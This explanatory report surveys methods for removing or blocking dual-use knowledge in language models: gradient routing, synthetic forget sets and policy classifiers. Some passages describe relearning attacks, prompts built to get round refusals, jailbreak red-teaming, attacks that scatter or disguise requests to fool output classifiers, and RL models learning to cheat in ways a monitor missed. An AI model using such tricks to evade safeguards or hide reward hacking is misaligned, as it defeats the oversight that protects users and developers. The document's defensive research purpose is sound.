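SGTM needed 92 million tokens to recover its biology, about two thirds of all the biology in the original corpus, so deleting the reserved parameters seems to have removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it. The SGTM model was also slightly worse at everything, which could explain part of its resistance. To check, the team repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weak filter, but its biology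 improved faster at the start, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been easy to restore.

### A separate module for each topic

A provider may want to restrict several topics independently. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In an ordinary model, each layer contains one large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted topic. The output of the combined block is

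h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the block's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability the provider chooses. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. Occasionally, a randomly chosen module also switches on and learns from that text, which helps the core work with or without the modules.

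Roland and colleagues measured their results with a compute ratio, which is 1 minus the compute penalty. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. They compared GRAM with three other methods:

- filtering, with a separate model for each combination of topics;
- low-rank adapters (LoRA), small add-ons that they trained on one topic each and attached to a filtered model;
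- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about prohibited text.

The table gives their results for a model with 26 million parameters and four restricted topics in children's stories, such as encounters with aliens.

| | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
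| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, because predicting an alien story depends mostly on knowing ordinary English. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt's restriction almost disappeared after a little retraining.

When the core never learned from restricted text, this small model had a ratio of 0.88 on topics kept and 0.69 on topics removed. Always letting it learn from that text raised the ratios to 1.04 and 0.89. A provider deciding how often the core learns from restricted text therefore has to trade isolation against quality.

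In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens from each of four dual-use domains, meaning subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. In this test, the core learned from half of the dual-use batches.

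GRAM again closely matched filtering, both on the domains it kept and those it removed. Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM produced all five in one run. LoRA did about as well as GRAM with the same training compute. So when labels are complete, a provider can get about the same result by filtering the corpus and adding the restricted topics back as adapters, without changing how it pretrains the model.

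GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens from each removed domain, or 1.3% of that domain's training text, which it could repeat up to 200 times. The relearning test on Wikipedia used up to 92 million tokens on a much smaller model. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

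They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the dual-use text fixed at 1% of the general text. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. On the removed domains, larger restricted models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that larger models were still better at those domains in absolute terms. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because the team trained only one model per method at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the domain it kept was unusually high, which the team attributes to a change in how it combined gradients.

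### When half the labels are missing

All of those tests used fully labelled training data. In another test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated all the unlabelled text as general. For GRAM, they switched on every module whenever the model read unlabelled text and let the whole model learn from it.

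| | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | about 0.99 | 0.85 |

The paper gives a single comparison figure of 0.99 for general text, so LoRA's exact score may differ slightly. The gap is large on the removed domains, where filtering and LoRA left the model as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through training, while GRAM left it only as good as one 60% of the way through. The team had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary block to 1.25% to get this result, and a provider might need similar trial and error.

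The comparison also favours GRAM because the filter treats the unlabelled half of the corpus as harmless. A sensible provider would train a classifier on the labelled half and run it over the rest. If the classifier found 90% of the remaining virology papers, the filter would miss 5% of all the virology in the corpus instead of 50%. The test shows that GRAM copes much better with unlabelled text than a filter that ignores the problem, but not how GRAM compares with a good filter.

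The bilingual experiment gives some reason to think that routing would still help, since SGTM had the better trade-off when only 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also varied the share of Spanish that a simulated classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. Filtering matched SGTM's removal of Spanish only when the classifier caught all of it, but filtering left the model better at English in most cases. The company could combine the approaches by routing the documents its classifier flags instead of deleting them.

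### Keeping access for trusted users

Suppose the company also sells its assistant to hospitals, whose pharmacists need dosing advice. With filtering, it would have to train a second model, whereas GRAM would let it train one model and switch the dosing module on only for the hospitals. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology.

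Each module can be on or off, so one training run with N modules gives 2ᴺ versions of the model. Four modules give 16 versions, which would take 16 training runs with filtering. This is only useful if the modules work together. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM predicted virology equally well with the virology module alone and with all four modules on, although they had never trained it with all four on. But switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. In the children's stories, GRAM could also handle 20 separate topics, although it removed them slightly less thoroughly than it removed four.

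SGTM is less suitable for this purpose because the version for trusted users would be poor at the restricted topic. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, Shilov and colleagues reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models (2026)* applies the idea to individual sources. Its method isolates what a model learns from each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, so that the provider can remove it later. A model trained this way had about the same average score on four general tests as an ordinary model. The method could suit a company that has to honour requests to remove particular documents.

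Switching a module off without deleting it protects a hosted service, where users can't switch it back on. The company would still have to check who its users are, because anyone with a pharmacist's password could get the doses. Before publishing the weights, it would have to delete the module. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring reserved neurons to detect when the model is using restricted knowledge.

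All of this is still a proposal. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Is routing better than filtering?

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that routing handles wrong labels better and also allows flexible access and monitoring. A commenter on the post replied that leading developers would probably choose the method that harmed performance less, which favours filtering. The commenter thought routing's main advantage was that it is practical in many more cases, because it can work with partial labels. Later experiments mostly support the commenter. With complete labels, filtering is simpler and removes about as much prohibited knowledge, without SGTM's loss of general knowledge. Routing has a clear advantage only when labels are missing or the provider needs several versions of a model.

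Another commenter worried that prohibited knowledge would spread from the reserved neurons into earlier layers during training. SGTM prevents this for labelled texts by freezing all the general parameters. GRAM allows some spread, because its core usually learns from some of the restricted text.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nearly all the tests with missing labels hid them at random. The labelled examples therefore covered the same kinds of text as the unlabelled ones, which is rarely true of real labels. If the pharmacist had marked only leaflets, the reserved neurons might not respond to forum posts, and the general parameters would then learn from those posts as usual. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that routing can spread to related material, but they don't show how far.

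In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested labels with systematic gaps, although they studied unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Their models, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned by trial and error and could earn rewards by cheating. A monitor caught some kinds of cheating and always missed others. Penalising the cheating it caught taught the models to cheat in ways it missed. Routing the detected cheating into removable parameters nearly eliminated both detected and undetected cheating in the largest model.

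This is encouraging, but part of the explanation doesn't carry over to pretraining. A model that already earns rewards by cheating in one way gains less from discovering another, whereas the text in a pretraining corpus stays the same whatever the model learns. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on fixed examples. Routing again worked well, but in that experiment they labelled a random 20% of the bad examples. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory tests, they didn't find the clear separation between parameters that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

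The experiments on knowledge also used small models, and the tests with missing labels used the smallest, with at most 400 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so the team measured only how well the models predicted text. Roland and colleagues relied on the same kind of measure. A model can become worse at predicting virology papers and still answer a dangerous virology question correctly.

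A routed model, like a filtered one, can use prohibited information that a user puts in the prompt. A reader discussing GRAM asked whether removal would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge. A reply under Roland and colleagues' post argued that it would, because a provider that runs the model itself can monitor what users supply, and because rebuilding a subject from scratch takes extra computation.

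Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. The models in these knowledge experiments only continue text, so a provider would still have to fine-tune them to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. If the company's example conversations included a few doses, fine-tuning the whole model on them could teach the core what pretraining had kept out of it. Fine-tuning with the dosing module off might avoid that, but the hospitals would then get a core and module that had not been trained together to hold a conversation.

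## Can examples written from a description replace real ones?

Suppose the company has only the legal department's one-sentence rule against dosing advice, with no leaflets and no pharmacist. Most of the unlearning methods described so far need examples of the text a model should forget. The company could have another language model write these from the rule, which would produce labelled examples within hours. The restriction would then depend on what dosing information that language model can produce.

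### From a topic name to a forget set

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, the provider supplies nothing but a topic name, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then writes the forget set in stages:

1. It lists 10 subtopics.
2. For each subtopic, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. This makes 800 bullet points.
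3. It writes five textbook-style chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in total.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

For dosing, the subtopics might include painkillers, injections and children's medicines. A chapter for pupils might explain why nobody should take extra tablets, while one for doctoral students might show how to adjust a dose for poor kidney function.

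The stages are meant to stop the model from repeating itself. The team measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a collection overlap, up to a maximum of 1. When the team asked for chapters directly, without the subtopics, audiences and bullet points, the score for biosecurity rose from 0.76 to 0.93.

### How do synthetic sets compare with real text?

The team used these sentences to unlearn biosecurity and cybersecurity in two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tried three methods: RMU, circuit breaking, and ELM, which trains a model to write about the topic as a novice would. They compared the textbook sentences with three other forget sets:

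- the texts that experts collected for WMDP;
- passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of two large public corpora;
- lists of key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the topic name in a single step.

The table averages the published results over the six combinations of model and method. "Hazardous" is the share of WMDP questions answered correctly, where guessing scores 25%. "General" is the average relative change on tests of mathematics, trivia and broad knowledge.

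| Forget set | Biosecurity: hazardous | Biosecurity: general | Cybersecurity: hazardous | Cybersecurity: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | | about 44% | |
| Experts' texts | 34.2% | −5.2% | 25.8% | −10.2% |
| Synthetic textbook | 38.1% | −8.7% | 27.2% | −3.7% |
| Filtered from corpora | 37.2% | −16.8% | 33.4% | −9.6% |
| Key facts | 54.2% | −3.8% | 30.8% | −2.2% |

For biosecurity, the experts' texts scored higher than the textbook in five of the six combinations, on a measure that gives equal weight to knowledge lost and ability kept. For cybersecurity, the two were close. The experts' texts look worse on general ability mostly because of one combination, circuit breaking on Mistral, in which the mathematics score fell from 50.2% to 3.7%.

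Using real text did not guarantee a good result. In biosecurity, the passages filtered from public corpora damaged general ability the most, perhaps because they contained a lot of ordinary writing that the model also unlearned. The key facts did little damage but removed much less prohibited knowledge, and none with RMU on Llama 3.

The third topic was Harry Potter, and the synthetic textbook was compared with text from the novels. Two rows of the published results repeat scores from other rows, so an average would be misleading, but RMU on Llama 3 gives a clear example. Unlearning with the novels cut accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 75.6% to 36.8% and general ability by 34%. Unlearning with the textbook cut accuracy to 26.2% and general ability by only 2.4%. Nearly every sentence in the textbook contains a fact about Harry Potter, while much of the text in the novels is ordinary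 storytelling.

Sentences a model never saw in training can make it forget, and Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) partly explain why in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*. They gave RMU and NPO forget sets that were incomplete, rewritten or watermarked, and both methods still worked as long as the core meaning survived. This fits the earlier finding that a random 5% of a forget set can work about as well as all of it.

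Synthetic text works less well with some methods. In the textbook study's test of MaxEnt on a Llama 3.1 model, the experts' texts reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 72.8% to 47.1%, but the synthetic textbook reduced it only to 72.7%.

### Should the model write its own forget set?

GPT-4o-mini may write about things the company's model never learned and miss things it did learn. *From Domains to Instances* therefore has the model that will undergo unlearning write the texts itself. Its system, BiForget, works in two stages when the target is a whole domain.

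First, the model lists concepts or characters from the domain and answers set questions about each. This step ends when new answers barely change the collection's variety. Second, the system looks for knowledge that ordinary questions miss. It sends the model 1,000 prompts written to get round refusals, such as by asking for the answer as a villain's speech. It also has the model write questions and answers, and keeps those in which even the least predictable words had a high probability, a sign that the model had memorised them.

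The paper gives a mathematical argument for this design. Let p be the distribution of the real prohibited texts and q that of the generated ones, with g(p) and g(q) the average gradients they produce. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then

‖g(q) − g(p)‖ ≤ L · W₁(q, p)

Here W₁ measures how far apart the two collections are, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one text to another. Generated texts that are closer to the real ones therefore give a more accurate unlearning update. But the argument depends on the unproven assumption that the model's own texts are closer to the real ones than another model's are.

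The next table shows accuracy on hazardous biology for Llama 3 8B, which scored 71.1% before unlearning. OBLIVIATE is an unlearning method from some of the same researchers.

| Method | Experts' texts | Synthetic textbook | Model's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4% | 33.0% | 26.5% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 60.2% | 29.3% |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1% | 59.2% | 24.4% |

The model's own texts worked best with every method, even though there were only 9,196 short passages, compared with the experts' 24,453. However, the ELM row conflicts with the earlier experiment, which used the same model and the same range of settings. There, ELM worked better with the textbook, which left accuracy at 45.0%, than with the experts' texts, which left it at 56.7%. Since two teams got opposite rankings from such similar set-ups, tuning and chance probably matter about as much as who wrote the forget set. The company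 should try several sets on its own model before it trusts any ranking.

BiForget worked less well on cybersecurity. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy was 33.9% using the model's own texts and 27.1% using the experts' texts. The team attributes this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, since it answered only 47% of the questions correctly before unlearning.

To remove a single statement, BiForget has the model reword it in different styles. The team tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They scored how closely each unlearned model resembled one that had never seen the forgotten authors, with 1 as the best score. For the smallest group of authors, rewording raised the score of one unlearning method, OBLIVIATE, from 0.08 to 0.92, while the other four methods gained 0.02 to 0.13. For the largest group, OBLIVIATE gained 0.01.

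### Unlearning facts as triplets

A request to forget often consists of a name and nothing else. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, treat everything a model knows about a person or event as a list of triplets. Each has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Their method works as follows:

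1. The original model writes several passages about the target.
2. The current model, which is partly unlearned after the first round, writes triplets about the target.
3. The original model checks the triplets, and the system discards any that it judges false.
4. A program turns each remaining triplet into a sentence and splits it after the target's name.
5. Training makes the second half of each sentence less likely, given the name, and also makes the passages from the first step less likely.

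Steps 2 to 5 repeat, so later rounds can catch facts that survived earlier ones. The training itself uses gradient ascent or NPO.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 30 real people, counting only facts that the model had known beforehand. With Mistral 7B, the triplet method and plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia text both reduced correct answers about the target to zero. However, the model could still give 84% of the facts it had known about other people after the triplet method, compared with only 12% after gradient ascent.

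The triplets covered just 38% of the target facts that Mistral could originally state, yet the model stopped stating the others too. The passages must have caused much of this loss, because without them the model could still name the person from a description 80% of the time. When the team supplied a list of relation types, such as occupation and place of birth, coverage rose to 88% and the model kept slightly more of its knowledge about other people.

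Doses seem to fit the triplet format, as in (drug, usual adult dose, two tablets), but the method removes everything about one subject, whereas the company wants to remove one relation from thousands of subjects. The company could ask for the dose of every drug on a list and leave out the general passages, although the experiments don't cover this use. Yamashita and colleagues also exclude procedures, such as how to make a bomb, which would matter most to a provider worried about weapons.

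Another way to find what a model knows about a name is to ask many times. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, describe a system called MAGE that does this. If the system asks about the target N times, it scores a related item v by

s(v) = (number of answers that mention v) / N

It keeps the high-scoring items, asks about each in turn, and builds a network of linked items. It then turns the links into questions whose answer is the target's name. For the retain set, it writes similar questions about the target's neighbours, such as other singers.

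On a test about famous people, gradient ascent with MAGE's questions reduced the score for the target person from 67.8 to 53.7. When the model wrote questions about the person without MAGE's search, the score fell only to 67.5. NPO with MAGE's questions reduced it to 33.0, but much of that forgetting was general damage, because the score for neighbouring facts also fell, from 69.0 to 40.4.

### Prompts that contain no secrets

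*Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Geometric Unlearning, which requires the target's name but no facts about the target. The provider collects a few safe reference prompts that lead the model to refuse or say it isn't sure, and records the model's internal state on each. The provider also writes 20 to 30 synthetic prompts that mention the name in different contexts. Training then moves the model's state around the name towards the states recorded on the safe prompts.

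Let μ be the average safe state, z the average state on the words around the name, and d = z − μ the difference between them. The safe states vary mainly along a few directions, and P keeps only the part of d that lies along those directions. The unlearning loss for one layer and one mention of the name is

L = ‖d‖² + 2‖d − Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

The first term pulls the state towards the safe average. The second penalises the share of the difference that lies in directions where safe states rarely vary. Tan and colleagues used four directions by default. To limit the damage, they also trained the model to match a frozen copy of itself on the rest of each prompt and on prompts about other names, including similar names.

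Tan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score on everything else fell only from 0.598 to 0.577. They then gave six other methods the same synthetic prompts. Five of them left an overlap of 0.62 or more. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.32, but cut the score on everything else to 0.23. The six methods probably did worse because they unlearn whatever their texts contain, and these prompts were built around a name instead of the facts.

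The method seems to suppress the facts rather than erase them. Changing the last two layers worked well, but changing early or middle layers had little effect, so the facts may still be present earlier in the model. On a measure of how easily someone could extract the original answers, the method scored 0.17, while the six other methods scored between 0.03 and 0.10 when they had the real data. Tan and colleagues say the method doesn't certify complete erasure.

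They also expect it to work less well with aliases, other languages and indirect mentions. This is a serious problem for topics, because a topic has no single name. For example, a user can ask about a dose by saying "can I have another one yet?", without using any word likely to appear in the synthetic prompts.

### Forgetting an image class or a named concept

Like language models, image classifiers can forget without real examples. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" and "ship". In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget a class without using any of its pictures. Their synthetic images deliberately look nothing like the class, which is almost the opposite of writing a textbook.

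The researchers trained a generator to produce images that the classifier rated as very unlikely to be dogs. Fine-tuning the classifier on these images with the label "dog" attached the label to meaningless patterns and broke its link with real dogs. The images also had to do little harm to the classifier's performance on other classes. A second, gentler round of fine-tuning on a small sample of real pictures from those classes repaired some of the remaining damage.

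On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on one forgotten class fell from 85.8% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine fell only from 90.2% to 86.4%, even though the team kept just 5% of the training photographs for those classes. A new classifier trained on that 5% alone scored 47.2%. To check whether the classifier had also lost the class internally, the team plotted its internal states. The forgotten class no longer formed a cluster, though a relearning test would have been stronger evidence of the loss.

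This trick relies on the classifier having one output for each class. A language model has no "dosing" output to attach to nonsense.

Image generators are closer to language models, and a provider can erase a concept from one using only its name. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Rohit Gandikota and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step the model predicts the noise ε in an unfinished picture x, with or without a prompt c. They trained a copy so that its prediction for the concept's name matched

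ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where ε comes from the original model. The bracket is the change that the name makes to the prediction, and subtracting it steers the picture away from the concept. The strength of the push is η. The original model supplies all the training material, so nobody has to collect pictures.

Later in 2023, Minh Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used a few example pictures to search for an artificial word that would make the model produce the erased concept again, and succeeded against all seven methods. The example pictures may have supplied part of the recovered concept, but the result suggests that erasing a concept by name mainly breaks the link between the name and the concept.

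### What the generator leaves out

A synthetic forget set can contain only what its writer knows and writes down. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the set doesn't match what the model learned. They taught a model some facts about 20 TOFU authors and withheld others. They then used gradient ascent on two forget sets. The first contained half of the facts the model had learned about these authors. The second contained the same facts plus an equal number the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

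| | Before | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set | 99.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Learned facts left out | 99.6% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| Facts about other authors | 99.5% | 65.8% | 41.2% |

With the first set, the facts the team left out became less likely, but only about as much as facts about unrelated authors did. Making the model forget half of what it knew about a person therefore had almost no specific effect on the other half. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved the forgetting and made the damage to its knowledge of other authors much worse.

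Kim and colleagues designed a system to reduce both errors. The model generates facts about a person, answers follow-up questions about details, and then answers each resulting question several times. The system drops facts on which the model's answers contradict each other. By their measure, 54% of the resulting forget set was still outside what the model had learned, compared with 91% when a model listed facts from memory.

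These results seem to conflict with the triplet experiment, where the model lost even the facts that the triplets missed. But Yamashita and colleagues also unlearned whole passages about the person, and continued until the model could no longer produce the person's name. That may have blocked every fact that depended on the name. A topic such as dosing has no name that all its facts depend on, so any doses the company leaves out will probably remain in the model.

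The choice of model to write the examples affects which doses they cover. An outside model might cover common painkillers thoroughly and a rare cancer drug badly, even if the company's model was trained on a lot of text about the cancer drug. The company's own model is less likely to write about drugs that were not in its training data, but it may fail to list a dose that it would reveal when asked differently. Either model might also write neat textbook sentences that don't resemble the way people write on forums. If the same model writes the company's test questions, the test will have the same gaps.

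The writer of the examples also decides the cases that a topic name leaves unclear, and nobody in the legal department would know how to decide them. A pharmacist could check a few hundred synthetic texts in a day, which would be much cheaper than labelling 5,000 real ones.

### Handling the helper and its texts

A model that can write a good forget set also has the prohibited knowledge. This hardly matters for dosing, but a provider that wants to remove knowledge of weapons has to keep a model that can explain them, at least until the set is finished. A commercial model with good safeguards may refuse to write the most important parts of the set.

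The forget set is itself dangerous, because someone could use it as ordinary training data to teach a model the topic. A leaked set would also save an attacker the work of finding good training material, which *Deep Ignorance* described as a possible obstacle. The textbook team published its datasets, which probably add little risk because they came from a small model that anyone could use. Publishing a set that matched the experts' knowledge would be much harder to defend. BiForget increases the risk by using tricks to draw out material that the model would normally withhold.

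Personal data creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues warn that people who send a provider the facts they want forgotten expose those facts again. The provider also can't easily tell whether the submitted facts include someone else's data or a hidden attack on the model. A name is safer to send and easier to check, but a system that then searches the model for everything about that name writes the person's data into a new file. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) tries to avoid the original data by adapting an attack that reconstructs training data from a model, and using it to make substitute personal details.

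Song and colleagues argue that European data protection law requires a provider to delete a person's data before unlearning starts. If that is right, rebuilding the data from the model to unlearn it is an awkward way to comply. The provider would at least need to restrict access to the rebuilt data and delete it promptly, but it would then lose the most direct way to check later whether the model still retains that information.

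## How can a written description be used to block requests and answers?

The company can enforce the legal department's rule by checking what users ask and what the assistant replies. It could give a language model the rule along with each message and ask whether the message breaks the rule. Or it could have a language model write examples based on the rule, train a classifier on them, and run the classifier on every message.

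With the first approach, an edit to the rule takes effect immediately. The second approach requires new examples and more training after each edit, but the classifier can be small, so each check takes less compute. This classifier works like those trained on collected requests, except that nobody has to collect or label the requests.

### Giving the policy to a model at the time of use

The simplest option is to add the rule to the assistant's instructions, but small models often fail to follow such instructions. *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions to avoid certain words, such as the names of companies or countries, on prompts that invited those words. Mistral 7B avoided all the listed words in 19% of its answers without any instruction, and in 39% with the instruction at the end of each prompt.

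They then searched for a better ending. Starting from the plain instruction, their program repeatedly swapped tokens to reduce

L = L_res + L_qual + L_sem

The first term falls as the restricted words become less likely, the second as the model's original answer becomes more likely, and the third as the answer gets closer in meaning to the prompt. The optimised endings, which can look like nonsense to a person, raised Mistral's rate to 56%. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the answers 0.69 without any restriction, 0.37 with the plain instruction and 0.41 with the optimised ending. The first two terms partly conflict, because about four in five of the original answers contained a restricted word. The method also needs a list of words to restrict, but a dose is written in ordinary words like "two" and "tablets".

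A second model could instead compare each conversation with the full policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy contained separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terms that no model could have learned before. The models had to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which scored best overall. The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that mistakes on different rules are independent.

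| Policy | Average number of rules | Exact list | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 96% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 96% |
| In invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 94% |

The exact-list scores understate how well the models can apply a single rule. Much of the drop between the first two rows could come from the longer policies. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time, its exact score on the second kind of policy rose to 51.5%, but its score on the first kind fell to 47.8%. This method also requires a separate check for every rule.

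Many of the mistakes came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had rejected, or attributed to someone else, as the chatbot's own view. A checker with this weakness might flag the company's assistant for warning a user *not* to take two tablets at once. With the second kind of policy, most models made the most mistakes on exceptions, often because one phrase seemed to trigger an exception that the rest of the conversation ruled out. GPT-5.5 also refused to assess 7.9% of the cases, and Zhang and colleagues left these out of its scores. A company using it as a checker would have to decide how to handle messages it refuses to assess.

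### From a description to a trained classifier

An early example of the second approach came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) wanted to stop specialised chatbots from answering off-topic questions, but they needed a detector before launch, when they had no data from real users. They wrote a description of the problem and its difficult cases. GPT-4o then produced over two million pairs of chatbot instructions and user messages, some on topic and some not, and they trained two classifiers on a small part of these.

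On GPT-4o's test examples, the better of the two classifiers had 99% precision and 99% recall. GPT-4o itself had 94% precision and 97% recall with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions. On a public benchmark of attempts to get round safeguards, the same classifier's precision fell to 76% and its recall to 68%, while the other had 84% and 82%. The benchmark tests a somewhat different task, which may explain part of the drop.

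Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a more elaborate version at Anthropic to block help with weapons. It works as follows:

1. People write a constitution, which here means a list of prohibited and permitted categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the prohibited categories included obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted ones included school chemistry and the uses of common medicines.
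2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs and language models vary these texts by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards.
4. The team trains an input classifier on the requests and an output classifier on the answers, adding a large pool of ordinary harmless text to both.
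5. They choose thresholds that catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false refusals below a set limit.

The output classifier scores an answer while the assistant is still writing it. After each token t, it estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

L = λL_LM − Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

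where the sum runs over the tokens and L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, which helps keep training stable. The system stops the answer as soon as pₜ passes the threshold. In the company's case, the score might rise at "the usual adult dose is", before the number appears.

The system can't take back text a user has already seen, so the training gradually replaces pₜ with the highest score so far. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 answers only after they had given harmful information. The company would have to stop answers sooner, because a dose may take two words, while a chemical procedure takes many sentences.

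### What did the classifiers stop, and at what cost?

Sharma and colleagues first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which would make it unusable as a product.

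They then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a much longer permitted list, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The tests included kinds of attack that the classifiers had not seen in training, but a program can't adapt as a determined person would. Using this version led to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

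The prototype's test also suits weapons better than dosing. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a long scientific process. They assume that an attacker completes each step with 95% probability when given a full answer and 50% when given half the detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they also assume that the protected model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

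0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Although this is not much lower than 0.95, the chance of completing 50 steps in a row falls from about 8% to about two in a million. A user who wants a dose needs only one answer, so the company would benefit little from this and should measure how often single requests get through.

The classifiers also block legitimate chemistry more often than the average refusal rate indicates. Among real user questions about chemistry, the practical version blocked 3.4% on top of those the model alone refused, nearly doubling the refusal rate. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the mistakes may be partly due to small classifiers handling advanced chemistry poorly.

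### Judging the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two kinds of attack on this design. In one, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and tells the model to put them together. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. For example, a user could ask the company's assistant to call tablets "biscuits". An output classifier that saw only "have two biscuits every six hours" would not flag it.

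Tricks like these can make the model's answers much worse. In one test, two attacks that combined scattering and disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the loss varied, so attackers may find versions that reduce accuracy less.

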